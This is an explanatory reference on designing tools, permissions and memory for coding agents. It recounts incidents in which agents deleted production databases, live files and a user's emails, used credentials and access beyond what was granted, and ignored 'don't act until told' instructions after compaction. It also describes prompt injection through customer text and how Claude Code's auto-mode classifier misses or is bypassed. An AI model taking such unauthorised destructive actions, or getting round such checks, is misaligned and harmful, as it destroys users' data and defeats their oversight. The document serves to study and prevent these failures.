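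Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had discovered this eleven days before the PocketOS incident, after trying to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one through the API and picking the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window in the company's documentation applied only to the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an agent, so this may have been a person's mistake. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API.

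### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database* that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable because it relies heavily on this self-diagnosis.

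The model wrote its reply after the deletion, in answer to a question that already implied fault, and a different question might have produced a different explanation. By then its context probably included the rules, the earlier steps and the news of the loss, which was enough for it to write a plausible confession whatever led to the original request. The model has no record of why it chose that action, except for any reasoning it wrote down at the time.

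Part of the agent's confession doesn't hold up. The agent admitted breaking a rule that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", but Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Deleting a database surely falls within the purpose of the rule, though not within its wording. Crane treats the confession as proof that the agent ignored explicit safety rules, but this rule may never have mentioned what the agent did.

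The log from before the deletion would be better evidence because it would show what the error message contained, whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and whether it wrote anything about the volume.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds. The press reports depend on the developer's post, which is no longer online, so the details come from one person's account.

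According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data. The agent had to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy of the files, called the mirror, and the agent began by clearing out the old one.

The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent had written its own Python script for the cleanup, which was supposed to skip symbolic links. Junctions work much like symbolic links, but Windows treats them as a different type, so the script followed them and deleted everything it found, 55,550 files in total.

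It also deleted the stored versions in the project's Git repository, so the developer couldn't restore the files from there. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how many files the developer recovered. The agent reported the damage truthfully, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

A similar accident happened to Sebastien Guillemot, another developer, while Claude was testing a cleanup script. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the test correctly identified his home directory as dangerous to delete, but the step that tidied up after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. In both cases the agent ran deletion code it had written for the task, which nobody had tested on disposable files.

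### Authority and effect

The main problem in the PocketOS incident was authority. Nobody had asked the agent to delete the volume, and Crane had created the token for another purpose, so the deletion would have been unauthorized even if the volume had held only test data. The developer with the mirror had given the agent a job that involved deleting the old copy, but that deletion went wrong because the script affected much more than its safeguard suggested.

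These causes need different fixes. To prevent another incident like PocketOS, a builder should look first at which credentials the agent can find and what they allow. To prevent another mirror accident, the builder should supply a deletion tool that has been tested on links and stop the agent from improvising its own. Both causes played some part in each incident, though. If the confession is accurate, the PocketOS agent also misjudged the effect of its request. The agent in the mirror accident had permission to delete files that the developer had told it to leave alone. It only needed to read those files to copy them, so if its account had had read-only access to them, the script would have failed harmlessly.

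Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such losses are tool failures and not really agent failures. Madden writes for Prisma, which offers its own product as a remedy, but his view makes good practical sense because most builders can change a tool but not the model. His argument fits the mirror better than it fits PocketOS, where a safer API would have saved Crane's database but left him with an agent that searches unrelated files for tokens and takes drastic steps without asking.

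### Instructions from third parties

Tools also bring in text written by people who have no authority over the task. To test the orders page, the agent might load recent orders, each with a delivery note typed by a customer. One note reads, "Please change the address on my account." The customer meant this for the shop's staff, but the model receives it as text alongside the developer's request and might act on it. People can also plant such text on purpose, an attack known as prompt injection.

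Scaffolding can mark returned text as data by placing it in a separate part of the context with a label for its source, such as "customer-written text from the orders table". The system prompt's rule that retrieved text is information, not instructions, can then refer to these labels. The scaffolding has to add the labels, because anyone who wrote part of the returned text could have put a false label in it.

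Leaving out text that the task doesn't need is safer still. Testing pagination requires only order numbers and dates, so the query tool can omit the delivery notes. When the agent has to read the notes, a builder should assume that the model will occasionally follow an instruction in one despite the label. An agent that reads customers' messages should therefore not also hold a credential for changing their accounts.

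An agent should still take into account text that it treats as data, such as a test failure with the message "package missing, run the installer". If the developer writes, "Do what ticket 214 asks", the ticket's description of the task has her authority, but her other rules still apply.

### Designing the tools for a task

A builder can start by listing the actions the task requires and granting access only to those. The agent working on the orders page has to read the repository, edit the page's code and run tests. It doesn't need to deploy anything or open the production database.

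A tool that needs a credential should hold it, so that the model never handles it. Railway's connection for outside agents partly does this. The user signs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. But an agent that also has a shell can still use an old token from a forgotten file, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection's predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The builder should search the agent's machine for old tokens and remove them.

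An agent can also have too little access to do its job. If the error message shows what access is missing, the agent can ask the developer for it.

The next step is to separate the agent's environment from the live one and test the separation. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it, and 614 junctions led out of the separate folder that held the mirror. A builder can create a worthless file in the live area and try to delete it using only the agent's tools and credentials. If the deletion succeeds, the separation has failed. For the shop, the agent could work in a disposable database of invented orders. The database needs many orders, because with only a few the page would load quickly whether or not the agent had fixed it.

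Tools with large effects should offer a preview. If the cleanup script had first listed each file by its true location, the list would have included 48,218 files outside the mirror. The tool could then have automatically refused to delete anything outside the folder the agent named, without a person having to read the list. The preview has to follow links the same way the real deletion does, and the tool should then delete only the listed files. Railway's dashboard similarly lets users review changes before they take effect. Some previews also need a person's approval, but that should be decided separately.

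Actions should be reversible by default, however the agent performs them. A delete tool can move files to a holding folder for a few days, and the scaffolding can save the repository's state before the first edit. At least one backup should be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't work.

Reversal has limits. Another Railway customer accidentally dropped a schema, which removed the tables inside it, and asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the same kind of rescue that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for deletions at that level. A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect tables deleted inside one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed at all, so the email tool in the shop's test environment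 should write its messages to a file.

Finally, a tool should report what it changed, where, and how to undo it. It should check the result after acting instead of repeating the request. A tool that reports "Deleted mirror" just because the agent asked it to delete the mirror would have hidden the loss of the live files.

The shop's tools might then look like this.

| Tool | What it can reach | What it returns |
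|---|---|---|
| `search_code` and `read_file` | The repository, except files that hold credentials | The matching text, with a notice if the tool cut it short |
| `edit_file` | The page and server code, but not the migrations folder | The lines before and after the edit |
| `run_tests` | A disposable database of invented orders | Which tests ran, and each failure in full |
| `measure_page` | The test copy of the orders page | The loading time and the number of orders fetched |
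| `add_index` | One new migration file and the disposable database; unavailable until the developer allows it | A preview, then the index's name, its location and the command that removes it |

The last tool, `add_index`, makes the developer's exception easy to carry out. When she writes, "Fine, add an index if you need one," the scaffolding can enable this tool and leave every other migration blocked. The agent names the table and columns to index, and the tool writes the migration, so the agent can't use it to add a new column. The tool could return "Added index orders_by_date to the test database. Columns unchanged. Production unchanged." Someone at the shop can apply the migration to production later, at a quiet hour.

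Narrow tools take time to write and maintain, and their descriptions take up space in the context, so a team won't build one for every job. For rare tasks, a general shell is reasonable if the builder confines it to a disposable environment with no useful credentials, where the agent can destroy only copies.

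## Choosing which actions need approval

An agent with limited access can still take actions the user doesn't want. The shop's agent may need to be able to push code to the shared repository, but the developer may not want it to push anything today. The scaffolding can check for her permission before an action takes effect.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the user's "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. It scores how far the agent exceeded the mandate separately from how much harm the unauthorised actions could do. For example, an agent that reformats ten unrelated files has gone well beyond its mandate, but the developer can undo that in a minute. An agent that overwrites a colleague's work with one unrequested command has exceeded its mandate by less but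 done more harm.

Agents do more than they were asked to even on harmless tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file when given the same request to tidy up a folder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that across the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, agents with permissive scaffolding took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, which few real requests include.

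### Five ways to settle it

| Method | What it uses to judge intent | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before each action | Everything the user knows, provided she reads the prompt | An interruption for every action |
| Fixed allow and deny rules | Whatever the author of the rule foresaw | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date |
| Isolated environment | Nothing; it only limits the damage | Setting it up and extending it for each new need |
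| Approval of a plan | The user's opinion of the whole approach | One careful reading, and perhaps a revision |
| Classifier that judges each action | The user's messages, compared with the action | Some delay and computing cost, and occasional wrong refusals |

Fixed rules are the firmest of these. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But these rules match a command, a file path or a web domain, and many things people want to forbid depend on something else. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what the commit contains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in developers' CLAUDE.md files with the built-in controls and found a matching control for at most 16.6% of the rules. Human labels suggest the true share is lower.

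An isolated environment limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the agent intends, but it doesn't make the agent's work match the request. If the agent rewrites the customer page inside a sandbox, the developer still has to find the change and remove it. Isolation also takes upkeep because every new capability has to be configured, and a task that needs network access breaks it.

Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user accepts a plan. She can accept it and approve each edit herself, accept it and hand the approvals to a classifier, or send it back. But if she started the session with the option to bypass permissions, Claude Code only tells the model not to edit and doesn't block edits. A plan also leaves details open. For example, "Add an index" doesn't specify which database the agent will run the migration on.

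### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every command may stop reading the commands, a problem called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions.

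These percentages are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. If one action in a thousand is unauthorised, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of prompts. The comparison with plans is also not like for like, because a plan contains many choices that could be wrong, and users normally reject a plan to ask for a revision.

People's settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These figures don't measure how often users approve something they shouldn't. Measuring that requires a test with prompts whose right answer is known.

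### How auto mode judges an action

In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August. According to the current edition of *Choose a permission mode*, it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code from version 2.1.283.

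An action passes through up to three steps:

1. The user's fixed rules apply first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it through. Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory mostly go ahead without review.
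3. The classifier judges the rest, mainly shell commands and network operations.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive the results of those calls, which could contain hostile instructions, or the agent's own explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision. When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A version with only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages evidently allow the classifier to recognise authorisation.

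If the results are left out and the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it invented.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode blocks this because the user never named that job, which may belong to someone else. It also blocks an agent that searches configuration files for other tokens after a login error, as the agent did at PocketOS.

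Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the order in which the classifier applies its rules. Hard denials, such as the ban on sending private data outside, hold even if the user asks for the action. Soft denials cover destructive actions, such as overwriting a repository's shared history with a force-push. A listed exception can lift a soft denial, and so can a user message that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

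In practice, auto mode guards against dangerous overreach more than overreach in general. If the agent tidies up the customer page while adding pagination, the classifier never reviews the edits because they only change files in the working directory.

The developer's "Don't change the database schema" counts as a boundary, and the classifier should block matching commands until she lifts it. The agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But Claude Code doesn't store the boundary as a rule, so compaction can remove it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. The agent could write a migration file without review, but running the migration would normally go to the classifier. After "Fine, add an index if you need one", the classifier would probably allow the migration on a test database. It would probably still block it on a production database, because auto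 mode blocks production migrations by default and she didn't mention production.

As a side effect, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification, unless the user's prompt or a stored procedure calls for questions. A developer who wants the agent to ask about page size or sort order needs to say so.

### What follows a refusal

The session continues after a refusal. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. Early versions included a reason, but in most sessions that text is now just "Blocked by classifier", so the agent may have to guess whether the problem was the action, the target or a missing permission.

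After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is available to ask, the agent keeps working without taking the action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and allow a retry, or say in her next message that she wants the action.

### People compared with the classifier

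The August study tested people on a prompt with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

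The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline supports the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only some of the mistaken approvals, since testers approved more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

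The study may overstate the gap. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at her own database. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that works from a list of dangerous actions. And the published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but poorer evidence of how well auto mode handles subtle cases.

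Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users may have been doing different work in the two modes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm.

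### Unauthorised actions that look reasonable

The March post reports a test on harder cases, 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

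In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. Rewording the classifier's prompt to fix this did more harm than good. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

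The same post reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions, measured on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Even this low rate matters, because unauthorised actions are rare too. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unauthorised.

- Of the 10 unauthorised actions, the classifier misses 17%, or 1.7 on average, and catches 8.3.
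- Of the 9,990 legitimate actions, it blocks 0.4%, or about 40.

About 48 actions are blocked, and only 17% of those blocks are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were unauthorised, the classifier would catch 83 and still block about 40 legitimate ones, so 68% of its blocks would be correct. The percentage rises because more of the actions are unauthorised; the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases.

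The next table applies other published rates to the original 10 unauthorised actions. In auto mode, a fast filter checks each action and flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what was flagged.

| Reviewer | Caught | Missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages of auto mode | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| The fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| People, at the August testers' rate | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |

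The second stage lets one more unauthorised action through and avoids about 800 wrong refusals. If anything, the last row overstates how well people would do, because it uses their rate on clearly dangerous commands. People would also have to answer thousands of prompts, and 10,000 prompts at 10 seconds each would take almost 28 hours.

Forty wrong refusals in 10,000 actions are tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after each, but they make a count of refusals hard to interpret. Gusto found a refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but most of those refusals could have been mistakes, and someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out.

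### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous operations tasks. The user's aim was always clear, but the request left open the exact target, the risk or how far the effects could spread. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. When the usual command for a cleanup task was unavailable, agents edited the files that record the system's state instead, to much the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

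Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. Their rates shouldn't go into the calculation above, which concerns ordinary work, but they show that auto mode may give little protection when a request is vague. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, but most edits in the working directory still skip it. Anthropic's reason is that people can review these edits through version control. That reasoning is sound for the orders page's code, but not for a file whose contents soon change something outside the repository.

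Other outside tests focused on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode can explain only a little of this result, because an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks. Willison (2026), an independent developer, asked for more outside confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher soon tried a different attack a small number of times and got past auto mode in most of them.

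### Dividing up the actions

Since each method fails in a different way, a builder should combine them. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running the feature in an isolated environment, and the August post recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This reference suggests the following division for the orders page.

| Action | Approval | Reason |
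|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and running tests on a disposable database | None | The agent can't destroy anything of value |
| Editing the page's code | Approval of the plan, then a look at the file differences | The developer can reverse the edits |
| Running a migration | An ask rule | She has forbidden schema changes but may make an exception |
| Pushing code or sending messages | An ask rule | Other people will see or receive the result |
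| Deleting production data | A deny rule, and no credential that would allow it | The task can't require it |
| Any other shell command | The classifier | Nobody can list them all in advance |

A deny rule on migrations would still block the agent after the developer had made her exception for the index. An ask rule also stops the agent every time, but lets her approve the action. It should cover few actions, because each one adds approval requests for her to answer.

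Some of the teams Vorwerck interviewed divide the work similarly. An engineer at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. A builder whose agent has no auto mode could set up a similar model.

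Cutting the number of approval prompts won't be enough if the remaining ones are hard to judge, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Each prompt should therefore describe the action's effect as well as the command. If it only says "Run migration 0042?", the developer has to open the file to find out what the migration does. A description such as "Add an index to the orders table in the test database. No columns change." gives her what she needs to decide, provided the scaffolding takes it from the migration itself and not from the agent's account.

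## Keeping the user's constraints in memory

An approval system can enforce the developer's ban on schema changes only while it has a record of the ban. In Claude Code's auto mode, the only record is a sentence in the conversation, which compaction can remove. If that happened, the agent would continue working on the pagination, and neither it nor the classifier would have any record that she had ruled out schema changes.

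### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction usually takes four steps.

1. *Trigger.* The scaffolding measures the history as it grows and starts compaction when the length passes a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Some systems start much earlier, because models tend to do worse as the context grows, even when there is room left. According to Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, Anthropic recommends a threshold of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.
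2. *Summary.* The scaffolding asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the history.
3. *Replacement.* The scaffolding discards the history and puts the summary into a fresh context, along with the system prompt.
4. *Continuation.* The scaffolding tells the model to carry on. The model now has only the summary to go by, so it can't tell what is missing.

Compaction summaries are very short. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. The length of the summary hardly depended on the length of the history. For example, one combination of model and prompt produced 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 tokens for a 100,000-token one. The second summary had to cover ten times as much material, including any rules the user had set, in almost the same space.

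The summary prompt also favours the goal over the rules. The instruction in Anthropic's documented prompt is to include whatever would help the model continue, such as the current state, the next steps and what it has learned, with no mention of constraints. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. Rules may also leave less evidence in the history. For example, the goal of adding pagination shows up in the plan, the edited files and the test names, but an agent that obeys a ban on schema changes produces nothing that mentions the schema.

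After the agent has worked on the orders page for two hours, the summary might read, "Goal: paginate the orders page and make it load faster. Done: page controls and tests. Next: speed up the query, perhaps by storing the order date in its own column." All of this could be accurate and useful, but it suggests a change the developer forbade.

A summary can also distort a rule. In a case that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. Omissions were much more common, though, and made up roughly 90% of the failures they found.

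### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email account. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main account. A screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent running deletion commands while she asks what is going on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

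Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletion to compaction, saying that the job filled the context window and the agent lost her instruction when the scaffolding compressed the history. That would also explain why weeks of testing had revealed no problem, if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. But the model could also have failed to follow an instruction that was still in its context, and only the text of the summary produced by compaction would show which happened.

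Wang and colleagues set up a similar task to see whether compaction could cause such a failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools for listing, reading and deleting them. The agent had to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but it was not to delete anything until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffolding compacted it once, using the prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then wrote messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

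The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different phrases, which gave 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the user's next message | 13 of 100 |

The summary had lost the rule in 75 sessions and kept it in 25. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%).

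This contrast is uncertain because only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule, and those five may also have been better in other ways. The drop from 30 deletions to 13 is stronger evidence because the sessions used the same summaries and mailbox and differed only in whether the rule was repeated.

Repeating the rule didn't always work. In some of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval, or asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The summary may have been partly responsible for these failures too. In one published session, it had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so a repeated rule would have conflicted with a false description of the task. A delete tool that refused to run without the user's approval would have prevented all these deletions.

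### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT to measure the problem more broadly. It uses 15 side constraints, such as "show me what you're about to do and wait", "use metric units" and "don't open the confidential folder". By default, they inserted one constraint into the first user message of a long history, compacted the history, and measured two things.

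- *Retention* is whether the summary still states the rule. GPT-5.4 judged this, and it agreed with a human on all 50 summaries they both labelled.
- *Compliance* is whether a model working from the summary follows the rule. The model receives a request such as "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late" and chooses between a response that obeys the rule and one that breaks it.

The histories came from chat conversations, tool-using agents and research agents. There were 50 histories of each kind and 15 rules, so each compaction method was tested on 750 cases per kind.

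The methods kept 17% of the rules on average. This headline figure matches the plain mean of 24 results that range from 0% to 98%, so it is a poor guide to any one system. Two of the methods don't write summaries, and one of these keeps only the five latest turns, so it loses a rule from the first message. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model tested, kept about half of the rules on average. With one prompt, it kept 98.0% in the research histories and 6.7% in the chats. Without GPT-5.4-mini, the overall average is about 6%.

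Compliance needs a correction, because a model choosing between two answers will often pick the right one by luck. The researchers therefore calculate "effective retention":

effective retention = (*C* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*)

Here *C* is compliance after compaction, *N* is compliance with a full history that never contained the rule, and *B* is compliance when the rule comes straight after the summary. A result of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means that compliance was no better than if the rule had never been given.

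When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-using histories with OpenClaw's prompt, *C* was 60.7%, *N* was 46.1% and *B* was 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or 28%.

In a fourth measurement, the model had the full, uncompacted history, including the rule, and complied in only 65.1% of cases. It was already neglecting a rule 100,000 tokens back. Compaction lowered compliance by 4.4 points, while placing the rule at the end raised it by 37.7. Compaction did more damage in a smaller test, where the model wrote its own responses and tool calls. Compliance was 73.4% with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule added to the summary. Both tests suggest that a larger context window won't solve the problem by itself, and that a builder should put the current rules near the end of the context.

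How the user states the rule makes some difference. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% in one setting. Rules also survived more often when the user stated them later in the history or repeated them, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 times.

Another limitation, besides the choice of models, is that the researchers inserted the rules into existing histories, many stitched together from separate conversations. Nobody in those histories had obeyed the rule or referred to it, so the summarising model may have treated it as unimportant. To check this, the researchers tested 126 rules that were already in GitHub issues when coding agents worked on them. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, so artificial insertion doesn't fully explain the rules being lost.

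### Newer models and real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues, who call the same suite COMPINT, tested stronger models on long tasks, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the coding agent OpenCode. The agents had to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild programs from scratch (ProgramBench) or train small language models (PostTrainBench). Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, so we can learn little from its results.

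They compared five methods, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens. The clearest differences were on PaperBench, where scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | What the scaffolding does | Effect on PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | Has the working model summarise its own history | The baseline |
| Pruning | Also clears old tool results along the way | Close to the baseline |
| Copy on disk | Also saves the full history to a file and tells the agent where it is | GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24; the others stayed close |
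| Dropping reasoning | Removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; the others did not fall |
| Smaller summariser | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | GPT-5.3-Codex lost more than half of its score (0.38 to 0.18) and GPT-5.4 about a quarter (0.59 to 0.43); Opus 4.6 stayed close |

No method reliably beat the ordinary summary on any benchmark. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 also made little difference. GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller window and did worse on PaperBench when compaction started early. With only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs of each, the experiments could have missed small effects.

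An agent that has forgotten its earlier work can still score well on tests because the work is on disk and it can read the files again. But the user's constraints are only in the first message, and a test score usually doesn't show whether the agent still remembers them.

ProgramBench made it possible to count the lost rules because its prompt sets three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth left out an average of 1.93.

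Rules that survive the early summaries tend to persist. If each summary had independently dropped a third of the rules still present, only (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, would have remained after ten summaries, but the tenth summaries contained about 36% of the rules.

One reason may be that a rule already in the summary takes up one short line, which the next summary can copy. Another may be that the models differ. Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73. If one model keeps nearly every rule and another loses nearly every rule in the first summary, the average will level off even though neither model's behaviour changes. The GPT models also compacted several times as often as Opus 4.6 at low thresholds, so they weigh more heavily in the later figures. This may account for part of the rise from one missing rule to two.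 It therefore makes sense for builders to inspect the first summary, using the model that will write it in practice.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat that included a compaction. One language model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force, and another judged that the next summary conveyed 81% of them. That is far more than CONPACT would suggest, but the two figures measure different things. The SWE-chat instructions came from Claude Code's users, not from inserted rules, and they include feature requests, which are part of the task itself.

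The type of instruction mattered most. Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, about six times the rate. These figures are rough. There were only 39 instructions about how to work, so the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 52%. A second judge from another company found more losses overall but the same broad pattern. A summary of the developer's request would therefore be more likely to keep "Add pagination" than "Don't change the database schema" or "Show me a plan before you edit anything."

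### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A lost rule does no harm if the agent never does anything the rule forbids. On ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues checked every rule after every summary in runs that had no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In SWE-chat, among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropping a rule causes violations.

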